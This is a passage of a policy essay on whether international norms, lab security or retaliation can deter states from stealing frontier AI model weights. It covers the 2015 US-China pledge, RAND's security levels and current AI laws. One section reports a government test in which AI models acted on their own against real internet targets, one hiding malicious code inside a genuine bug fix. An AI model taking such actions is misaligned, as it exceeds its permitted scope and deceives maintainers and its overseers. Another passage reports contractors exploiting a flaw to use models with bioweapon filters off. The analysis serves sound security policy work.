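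The diplomacy may deserve more credit than that. The sharpest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before the agreement, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Sanctions were under discussion then, and Beijing wanted a successful state visit. FireEye suspected that China might have arranged a lull to avoid embarrassment. But a lull arranged for the visit would normally have ended after it, and the numbers were still low the following May.

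The start of the decline best fits the 2014 indictments, which prosecutors announced that May. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's new chief executive, attributed the decline to both the indictments and his firm's 2013 report exposing the same military unit. The report alone was evidently not enough to start the decline, because there were still more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, fourteen months after it came out.

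China's military reorganisation is a serious rival explanation for the decline. Xi had been campaigning against officials who used state resources for private ends, and some Chinese hackers were working for hire on the side. A leader trying to control the hacking units would have wanted fewer unauthorised operations whatever Washington did. The formal reorganisation came only on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline, although the anti-corruption campaign began much earlier. US indictments should have protected US companies most, so separate trends for American and other victims would help test the explanations, but FireEye reported the decline for all 26 countries together.

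The intruders may also have become harder to see. Officials told the Washington Post in 2015 that the indictments had led China to move much of the work from the army to the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods among the groups it still observed, and one had kept the same tools since mid-2014. However, this evidence doesn't cover any groups that had escaped detection.

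A later criminal case makes concealment more plausible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* (2018) describes a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computers. By breaking into one of these companies, the hackers could reach its clients' networks, so a state using this method could steal a great deal with fewer break-ins. The campaign allegedly ran from about 2014 into 2018, through the whole period in which FireEye's numbers were falling.

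Most likely, the fall in theft was real, American pressure and Xi's reforms started it, and the pledge helped keep theft down for a year or two. It is unknown how much theft simply continued undetected. This is only modest encouragement for a norm against stealing weights, because the pledge came after US prosecutors had named individual Chinese officers and the White House had threatened Chinese companies, so it was never tested without that pressure.

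### Accusations that China broke the pledge

Experts disagreed in 2018 about whether the pledge was holding. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly broke its terms, and suggested that the word "knowingly" had encouraged China to distance itself from its hackers so that it could deny involvement. In July, James Lewis told a trade publication that most people thought the agreement was holding (Mitchell, *CSIS' Lewis*, 2018). By September, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) had concluded that China was clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Germany and Australia. Segal's summary of that work, *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, argued that the attacks should be judged by their economic impact rather than their number.

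The US Justice Department made the accusation on 20 December 2018, when it announced charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Prosecutors alleged that the two men belonged to a group called APT10 and acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The campaign through service providers had reached victims in at least 12 countries, including a bank, a biotechnology company and a mining company. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quoted the 2015 promise and said the alleged activity violated it. According to SecurityWeek, the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the activity violated China's promises to the United Kingdom and the G20.

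The dates strengthen the case, since the alleged thefts continued for years after the pledge. Other charges announced that autumn are less useful. For example, an October indictment over jet-engine technology covered alleged hacking from January 2010 to May 2015, all before the pledge, according to The Washington Times (2018).

The evidence of intent is weaker in the APT10 case. Rosenstein argued that many of the victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had prioritised. That is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but the Justice Department's announcement did not name any Chinese company that had used the stolen data. The group had also allegedly taken information from NASA centres and the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which is ordinary spying by the standard the United States applies to itself.

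Later counts suggest the decline did not last. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, by ASPI researchers, describes a temporary dip after 2015, then a tripling of cases between 2017 and 2022. In ASPI research funded by the US State Department, Priyandita and Hogeveen report a fourfold rise in cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property between 2015 and 2023. These figures cover many countries, so they do not measure Chinese compliance.

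Publicly reported cases are also a poor guide to the amount of theft. The Strategist's article counts about 40 state-sponsored cyber-espionage operations worldwide from 2014 to 2016, while FireEye alone recorded 262 Chinese compromises over a slightly longer period. One operation can include many compromises, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the later rise could come from better reporting.

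The G20 has done little to maintain the norm. Priyandita and Hogeveen note that Indonesia, India and Brazil each left the subject off the agenda when they held its presidency.

### Applying the pledge to model weights

Much of the wording of the 2015 promise against commercial cyber-espionage suits weights better than norm 13(f) does. The promise covers confidential business information, which includes unpublished weights, and these are very probably trade secrets too. Unlike the norm, it does not depend on whether the theft causes damage, or whether the target provides a public service or is designated as critical infrastructure. It also covers hacking that a state knowingly supports.

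The pledge's wording fails in its purpose clause, which covers only theft intended to give a country's companies an advantage. A government that steals a model to guide weapons or analyse intercepted messages therefore does not break the pledge. Banerjee finds two motives for state theft most convincing. The pledge would often not cover the first, misusing a model without its safeguards. It might cover the second, gaining early access to a model that speeds up AI research, depending on who does the research.

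The United States has widened this gap by treating advanced AI as a matter of national security. Kurosaki sees the 2025 export control as evidence that weights deserve legal protection. Under the logic of the pledge, the same evidence helps the thief, because a foreign agency that takes a strategic asset can describe the operation as national security espionage, which Washington has always accepted. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke 2021) makes a similar point about dual-use technologies and notes that neither president ever explained where the dividing line lay.

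Suppose an intelligence service copies an unreleased foreign model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The service wants the model's help breaking into military networks but lacks the computing power to run it at scale, so it asks a domestic AI company to host the model. The company's engineers also use the model to write code for their next commercial product.

A single theft has now served both an army and a business. The victim's government would say that the company gained an obvious competitive advantage. The accused government would reply that it acted for security reasons and that the commercial benefit was incidental. The pledge does not specify whether commercial gain must be the only purpose, the main purpose or just one of several. FireEye had the same problem with stolen navigation technology, and concluded that it could not reliably classify such thefts without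 seeing how the thief used the data. Stolen weights may be used entirely inside a government data centre, where that use would be hard to observe.

Governments could repair the wording by changing "with the intent" to "with the intent or effect" and adding a promise not to pass stolen weights to any company. The service in the example would then break the promise when it brought in the AI company, whatever its original reasons. Governments could accept these changes without giving up military espionage. But theft for purely military purposes would remain allowed, and outsiders would struggle to detect a company that used the stolen model only internally.

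To close the gap fully, states would have to drop the purpose clause and agree not to copy a frontier model's unpublished weights without permission "for any purpose, including military or intelligence purposes". Norm 13(k) on the UN list already works this way, protecting emergency response teams regardless of the attacker's motive. Under a rule based on the target, the victim also would not have to prove what the thief intended.

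A ban on stealing model weights for any purpose would be a much larger concession than the 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-espionage. The United States had already said that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so by its own account the pledge required no change in its behavior. Under the broader ban, it could not steal a rival's most capable models even when its intelligence agencies badly wanted to know what those models could do.

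Even a rule with the right wording would have to work better than the 2015 pledge did. A 90% fall in intrusions was a considerable success when Chinese groups were breaking into dozens of companies at a time. But only a few developers hold frontier weights, and a single successful theft gives a state the whole model.

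## The case for relying on security and retaliation instead of norms

If one successful theft gives a state the whole model, states have to keep a promise not to steal nearly every time. Sceptics doubt that states would keep any promise that reliably. They would make weights very hard to steal and retaliate against any state that steals them. Strategists call the first approach deterrence by denial, because the attacker expects to fail, and the second deterrence by punishment, because the attacker expects the retaliation to outweigh the gain.

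The argument starts from how much a state could gain by stealing model weights. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter review of the company's safety disclosures, describes a model that Anthropic kept for its own use in the summer of 2026. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which some customers could use. Unlike a stolen jet engine design, a stolen model of this kind could help with most technical work a government wants done, including building the next model.

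Breaking a promise not to steal weights would also carry little risk. Many of the national security experts interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) said that the vast majority of the attacks they know of by well-resourced states never become public. A government could therefore agree to a norm, keep stealing and deny it, while a government that kept its word would fall behind.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

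Most of the debate about laboratory security now uses the scale from that 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compared their views with published records of real attacks. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and existing access they have for a single operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, would probably defeat the matching class of attacker.

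| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
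| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5 to stop. If frontier weights are as valuable as the sceptics believe, they would be a target of one of those few operations.

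The researchers then listed 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Some are digital, such as software flaws and stolen passwords, and others go through suppliers, buildings or staff. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic protection. A defence against a route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight routes were infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may leave all eight open.

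A thief needs only one complete way in. Excellent software security does not make up for a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, or for an engineer who takes bribes.

At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few closely managed places, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying hard, and maintains two independent layers of protection. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight, and the weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", even though RAND had left out measures that would need novel research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level.

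Defenders have one physical advantage, which is the size of a frontier model's weights. They take up terabytes, so a developer can look for or block unusually large transfers, and nobody can memorise them. RAND's experts argued heatedly about how well limits on outgoing data work and how much they disrupt ordinary use. The methods behind a model are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* counts 44 ways to obtain them and notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of these methods.

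RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's lists of security measures are a compromise between these opinions, and nobody has publicly tested them against such an operation. If the pessimists are right, security alone cannot stop one, however much developers spend.

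### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. That is at least two levels below what RAND thinks is needed to defend against a top-priority state operation. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that their security was well below what they needed against a state as capable as China.

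According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force, because outsiders cannot easily see how many employees can reach the weights, how closely the company watches them, or whether two layers of protection are really independent. RAND could therefore have rated Anthropic too low, but it could also have missed weaknesses and rated it too high.

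Anthropic's disclosures make a large underestimate unlikely. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop either group, and that it was investing heavily to change that.

Anthropic's safeguards follow its own standard, ASL-3, which differs from RAND's SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, says ASL-3 covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. RAND's third class of attackers is similar, but RAND also expects protection from insiders, while Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall slightly short of SL3, which is roughly where the reviews place Anthropic.

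The blogger lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, but redacted the caveats from the public version without revealing which six. The redactions may keep useful information from attackers, but they also prevent other governments and the public from judging how strong the protection is.

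Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. It also expects that as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

A smaller incident shows that unauthorized access can go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models beyond their assigned work. The path stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it within a day. The contractors took no weights, and they got in through a supplier's platform that was presumably less well guarded than the weights. Still, Anthropic discovered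 this access only through a tip, and it might not detect a spy without one either.

### What AI does to the cost of an attack

RAND's classes are based on the assumption that skill is expensive, and AI is weakening that assumption. Fortune (2026) reported in April that attackers without advanced technical skills could launch highly automated attacks on thousands of systems at once. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models acted on their own against real targets on the internet. They took 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix.

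RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, one of which is tampering with code that other organisations build on. The model worked through several steps of such an attack without a human operator. If AI can do this kind of work, a state's headcount is a less reliable guide to how many attacks it can carry out.

These runs are weak evidence about the theft of weights, and they do not show that AI agents can already steal a frontier model by themselves. The models ran without their usual safeguards, fewer than one run in ten led to any action against a real target, and the model that tried to plant the malicious code had picked the wrong project. A thief would also have to stay hidden inside a developer's network and move terabytes of data out.

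It is more defensible to conclude that attackers can try more often. RAND's scores describe a single operation, and its researchers note that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt is independent and has a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The true figure could be lower because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, but a state that used to ration its specialists can now tolerate more failures.

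Ordinary customers do not get these models with the safeguards off. A foreign intelligence service would have to defeat the safeguards, wait for a freely available model with the same skills, or steal the weights. If it stole the weights, it could use the model to make later thefts easier.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but ekr (2026), in a July working draft on AI security policy, judges that attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. Anthropic (2026), in a September threat intelligence report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, at every stage of an operation. Developers have a commercial interest in presenting their models as powerful, but Anthropic's warning is consistent with the British test.

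### Making thieves pay

Supporters of retaliation can cite much of the evidence about the 2015 pledge, since most of the fall in reported Chinese intrusions came before Obama and Xi agreed to it. On this reading, the pledge formalized a decline that threats of retaliation had already caused.

The United States has since adopted a more specific law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It directs the president to sanction foreigners who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens the country's security or economy. Weights would very probably qualify as trade secrets. Because the act also covers those who benefit, it could apply to a company that knowingly runs a model stolen by an intelligence service, even if nobody could prove who ordered the theft. Investigators would still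 have to show that the company had the model.

Sanctions hurt companies that need American customers, banks or technology. They matter much less to an intelligence service that runs the stolen model in its own data centre. Indictments are similarly weak against foreign intelligence officers, who lose little more than the freedom to travel abroad if they stay in their own country. Indictments work better against insiders whom the police can arrest, such as Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose guilty verdict for theft stood.

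Some proposed legislation would help defenders rather than impose penalties. In June 2025, House members from both parties introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries.

A little over 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, consulted for *AI Security Priorities*, ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft or sabotage of AI first in importance, ahead of every technical measure. They evidently think the government needs a clearer policy. Some of the paper's authors sell security services to AI companies, but those services do not include a government deterrence strategy.

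The most ambitious plan for deterrence is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state about to control superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would threaten its rivals' survival, and that the rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

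The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on the project, then covertly disrupt the training of its models. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Since every state would expect this response, none would make an all-out attempt at dominance.

This argument is about deterring a race to superintelligence, and it applies poorly to theft. The strategy's escalation ladder starts with espionage against a rival's AI project, so a government that adopted the strategy would want agents inside foreign laboratories. It might even welcome a theft that narrowed another state's lead.

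Theft matters more to the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include protecting model weights here, along with controlling advanced chips and putting safeguards on models. They expect rival powers to share this aim, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. A state can share it and still steal weights. Its copy could leak in turn, so it has a reason to guard the copy but little reason not to steal.

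### Objections to relying on security

Critics object that SL5 may arrive too late. RAND expected some of the work to take years, including changes to how companies build data centres, and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Yet the models that states might want to steal already exist, and work on SL5 that begins now would not protect weights stolen next month.

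RAND's researchers recommend starting the slowest parts of the higher security levels while still completing the lower ones. SL4 would be useful even before the higher levels are in place, since it should stop most ordinary operations by state groups. Imperfect security still helps because a thief who has to mount a top-priority operation must give up some other operation.

Strong security also slows research. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that developers would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access, and that these measures could delay new models. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

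One reply is that researchers can often experiment through a restricted interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights, which RAND thinks would remove much of the conflict between security and productivity. Another is that a lead is of little use if a rival can steal it, so accepting a delay of some months to protect it might be reasonable. The second reply is stronger for a country than for a company. A developer that slows down alone bears the whole burden of the delay and may lose customers to competitors that don't, while the rest of the country shares the benefit.

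Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that market forces alone will not produce enough security, even though companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it. Rosen wants the government to give the laboratories classified threat assessments and specialist help. If they are right, relying on security depends on public policy almost as much as relying on a norm does, but a government can make security policy without its rivals' consent.

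### Objections to retaliation

Sanctions imposed after a theft cannot take the weights back, so retaliation can only work by deterring states from stealing them. It can do that only if a state expects the victim to detect the theft, identify who did it and respond. Even then, a government that expects to gain years of progress from the weights may accept the sanctions.

Retaliation can also escalate a conflict, especially when the victim blames the wrong party. Sanctions can prompt counter-sanctions, and a cyberattack meant to destroy a stolen copy could damage other systems in the same data centre. The thief might not be able to tell whether the attack was a limited reprisal or the start of a larger campaign.

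Defenders of retaliation reply that governments can begin with mild measures and announce in advance what would lead to harsher ones. The events of 2014 and 2015 give them some support. China responded to the indictment of its officers by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues, and sixteen months later the two presidents made their deal. But the American penalties were light and the thefts involved ordinary trade secrets, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if the United States disabled a Chinese data centre to destroy a stolen frontier model.

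Better security could even make the stand-off in *Superintelligence Strategy* more dangerous. A laboratory at SL5 would be very hard to spy on or sabotage quietly, so a rival that feared its work might turn sooner to open attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose precautions such as building data centres away from cities and agreeing on inspections, but inspections would require much of the cooperation that this view considers unlikely.

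### Whether the view leaves room for norms

The strictest version of this view is that there should be no norm at all. If states will always steal a sufficiently valuable model when they can, a norm restrains only the honest ones and may lead a complacent company to think diplomacy has solved its security problem. A government that holds this view would also refuse to give up spying on its rivals' models.

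Most of the evidence supports a weaker version of this case, which ranks norms second. RAND's security levels don't depend on what states have promised, and developers would need strong security under any norm because criminals and terrorists would not be party to it. But security also improves a norm's prospects. At SL2, many governments and criminal gangs could steal the weights, so a promise by a few states would barely reduce the risk. At SL4, perhaps only a few states could steal them, and only by making the theft a top priority, so a norm would need to bind only those states.

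A norm would help retaliation more directly. A state that wants to deter theft has to say which acts it will punish, and others have to believe it. It could do this with a unilateral warning, but if other governments had already agreed that copying weights was unacceptable, they would find it easier to join in sanctions and harder to dismiss them as an attempt to protect American companies. A government that keeps the right to steal its rivals' weights can still punish thieves, but it would have trouble winning other governments' support.

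## The case for duties that do not depend on identifying the thief

Bans on theft and threats of retaliation both work much better if somebody can identify the thief. Supporters of a fourth view plan for the possibility that nobody can. They think the useful lesson of the UN cyber norms is in the half that sets out what states should do to protect their own systems and help each other. Other governments can often see whether a state does these things, even if no attack is ever traced.

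This view shares the sceptics' emphasis on security, but it treats security as something states owe each other. If criminals steal a dangerous model from an American company, they can use it in Brazil or Japan, so those countries have an interest in how well the company guards it.

### What others must know to see a breach

The table sorts the eleven norms by who must act and by what other governments would need to know to say that a state had failed to follow them. This grouping is an interpretation, since the 2021 United Nations report does not sort the norms this way.

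| Norm | Who must act | What others must know to see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 13(a) Cooperate on stability and security | Every state | Whether it joins in common measures (the wording is too loose for a clear breach) |
| 13(b) Consider all the evidence after an incident | The victim state | What it considered before accusing anyone |
| 13(c) Do not knowingly allow wrongful acts from one's territory | The state whose territory an attacker uses | Where the activity came from, what that state knew, and what it then did |
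| 13(d) Cooperate against terrorists and criminals | Every state | Whether it shares information and helps with prosecutions |
| 13(e) Respect human rights online | Every state | Its laws and how it treats users |
| 13(f) Do not damage critical infrastructure | The potential attacker | Who carried out or backed the operation, and that the damage was deliberate |
| 13(g) Protect one's own critical infrastructure | The state that has the infrastructure | Its security rules and how well operators follow them |
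| 13(h) Answer requests for help | The state that receives the request | What the request contained and how the state replied |
| 13(i) Keep the supply chain sound | Every state, mostly through rules for suppliers | Those rules and, if a state planted a hidden function, which state it was |
| 13(j) Encourage the reporting of vulnerabilities | Every state | Whether people can report flaws safely and whether the state shares remedies |
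| 13(k) Leave emergency response teams alone | The potential attacker | Who harmed the team, or which team carried out an attack |

Nobody can attribute a breach of norm 13(f) or 13(k) to a state without identifying the attacker. Norm 13(h) is probably the easiest to check. The UN experts suggested standard forms in which a state acknowledges a request and says what help it can give, on what terms and by when. Two governments that used these forms would have a dated record of every request and reply. However, a state could answer every request promptly and never find anything. The record would not show how hard it had tried, and the experts did not expect it to "ensure a particular result".

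To judge whether a state follows norm 13(g), outsiders can read its security laws and see whether it has a regulator with staff and powers. It is harder to learn whether its defences work, because the state has good reasons to keep the details secret.

Outsiders can only partly check whether a country follows norm 13(j). The experts suggested legal protection for researchers who look for software flaws, and anyone can see whether a country provides it. But outsiders can't count the flaws that its intelligence service has found and kept for its own use. A government could run an excellent public reporting scheme and still defeat much of its purpose by withholding those flaws.

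### Norm 13(c) and due diligence

Norm 13(c) falls between these groups. Under it, a state is accountable for what it knowingly allows on its territory, whoever is responsible for the operation. A victim has to establish where the activity came from and what the host state knew, but not who carried it out or who paid them. The experts added that a formal notice does not imply that the host is responsible for the operation. A victim can therefore complain without accusing the host of theft, which should make the complaint easier to answer.

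ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, breaks norm 13(c) into practical steps in its checklist for carrying out the UN norms. The steps include opening a channel for foreign complaints, training police to catch intruders, and teaching government lawyers about "due diligence". For norm 13(b), the checklist suggests that a government ask whether it can attribute an incident and whether formal attribution would serve its interests. A government can take all the steps for 13(c) without answering either question.

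In law, due diligence is a duty to make a reasonable effort rather than to achieve a result. The best-known case is the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters. The court never established who had laid the mines. It held that Albania must have known about them, because nobody could have laid a minefield so close to a watched coast unnoticed, and that it should have warned passing ships.

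That inference is much harder to make about a computer network. Stolen data can pass through a rented server in minutes, and the host country's government will normally not know. This is one reason states disagree about how far the duty extends online.

States disagree about whether due diligence, the duty to keep others from using their territory for wrongful cyber acts, is legally binding. The UN experts wrote that states "must not use proxies" to commit such acts, but only that they "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory to commit them. The Netherlands regards due diligence online as binding law, while the United Kingdom and Israel have said that states' practice does not yet establish such a rule. If it were binding, a victim state could take countermeasures against a host state that did nothing, even if the host had no part in the attack.

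States also disagree about what a host should know. The experts' notes cover only what a state knows or has been told. A stricter test would include what it should have discovered, but governments would then have to watch their networks closely. ASEAN's checklist goes partway by suggesting "active threat monitoring". Small states may fear blame for attacks they cannot detect, and countries with large data-centre industries would receive the most complaints.

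Another difficulty is that norm 13(c) applies to "internationally wrongful acts", and it is unclear whether copying weights is one. Lawyers normally reserve the phrase for acts of states, so an ordinary criminal theft might also fall outside the norm, although the experts' notes mention non-state actors. A duty written for weights would work better if it referred to copying them without the developer's permission.

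### Five duties for model weights

Suppose a British developer discovers that someone has copied its newest model through a rented server in Finland, but nobody knows who did it. Protective duties would still require several governments to act.

Before the theft, Britain should have required the developer to secure the weights to a stated level, such as SL4 on RAND's scale. This is norm 13(g) applied to AI developers. The level needs to be stated because an inspector cannot check compliance with "appropriate measures", the phrase in 13(g).

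After discovering the theft, the developer would report it to the British government, which would tell other governments that a copy had been stolen. No UN norm requires this, though norm 13(j) is similar in spirit. The duty would cover only thefts that the developer notices, and a company that kept quiet might escape blame unless an employee spoke up.

Britain would then ask Finland for help, and Finland would reply within a fixed time, as under norms 13(c) and 13(h). The most useful help would probably be to preserve the server's records before the hosting company deletes them. Finland could do this without taking a position on who rented the server.

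If the copy later turned up in a data centre in a third country, that country would have a duty not to host or use weights it knew were stolen. It would breach that duty by keeping the weights after being notified, so nobody would have to reconstruct how the copy got there. The British developer could give hosting companies a digital fingerprint of the weight files, but a thief could defeat it by changing a single number. Testing how a suspicious model behaves would work better, but it would require the host to look at what its customers are running.

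If the stolen model could help someone attack banks or design a pathogen, Britain would also have to warn others about what the model can do. Albania failed in a similar duty in the Corfu Channel. Governments may be reluctant to give such warnings because they could alert the thief that the theft has been noticed and show criminals how to use the model. Warning only other governments' security agencies would avoid some of these risks, but the warning would not reach every hospital or company in danger.

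### What existing codes and laws require

Developers already have several commitments to protect their weights, but most don't specify how strong the protection must be. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, encourages them to invest in security controls, such as protection for model weights. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024, companies including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. Neither text sets a level of protection, so a company that spends anything on security can say it has complied.

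The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. In Commitment 6, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, and promise to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

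Whether a developer's security is adequate depends on the "Security Goal" that it specifies. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the protection of unreleased parameters and defences against insiders among the measures that the code calls for. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may demonstrate compliance with the act in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

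State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) holds AI developers to their own published plans. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. It must then follow the framework, and it may not make materially false statements about doing so. Violations carry civil penalties.

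A Californian developer can therefore choose a modest standard and fully comply with it. It may also redact details to protect its security if it explains the redaction as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years. California's approach is still stronger than the Hiroshima code, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with a written promise and an attorney general can act if the company breaks it.

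The two systems differ more over reporting a theft. Under the EU code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights, according to the law firm act legal's guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If they lack some information at first, they report what they know and note what is missing, so a developer can report a theft long before anyone has a suspect. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so an American company that follows the code would be telling a foreign authority about a theft in the United States.

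In California, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days to report the theft, or 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for years without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause. The state reviews some of the law's definitions every year, but not this one. California could make the law far more useful against theft by foreign states by deleting the injury condition.

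The September 2026 White House accord has almost the opposite strengths. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes their promise of four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test them, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board. But the controls concern what models can do and whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the description of the four layers does not mention the theft of weights.

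The accord set no dates, but its signatories agreed on some in early December 2026 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Missing any of these deadlines carries no legal penalty, since the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

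Even so, six companies, including several of the most likely targets, will soon have outside auditors. The simplest improvement would be to have those auditors also examine how the companies protect their model weights. They could use the European code to determine what to audit and RAND's scale to set the level of security to audit against.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety and security chapter of the EU code may indicate what will be expected of developers worldwide. That seems plausible for security standards and reporting deadlines, because a company with customers in Europe may find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. It is less plausible for the duties to help foreign investigators, refuse stolen weights and warn other countries. Those are duties between governments, and none of these five instruments creates them.

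### Checking another state's security without learning its secrets

A government that promises to secure its developers' weights to SL4 will want to know whether its rivals have done the same. Inspections are the obvious way to check, but a thorough inspection shows the inspectors where the defences are weakest, which is information a spy would want.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the best-known review of such problems. It covers how governments could locate AI chips, confirm that a data centre is not doing a large training run, and ensure that an evaluation tests the right model. It does not cover how one state could check another's weight security, so applying its methods to that problem takes some guesswork.

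They conclude that most technical methods need years of research, but that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could start visiting data centres at once to count chips and install cameras. They could also check weight security without reading any files, by looking at what is visible from outside the machines, such as who can enter the building and which cables leave it.

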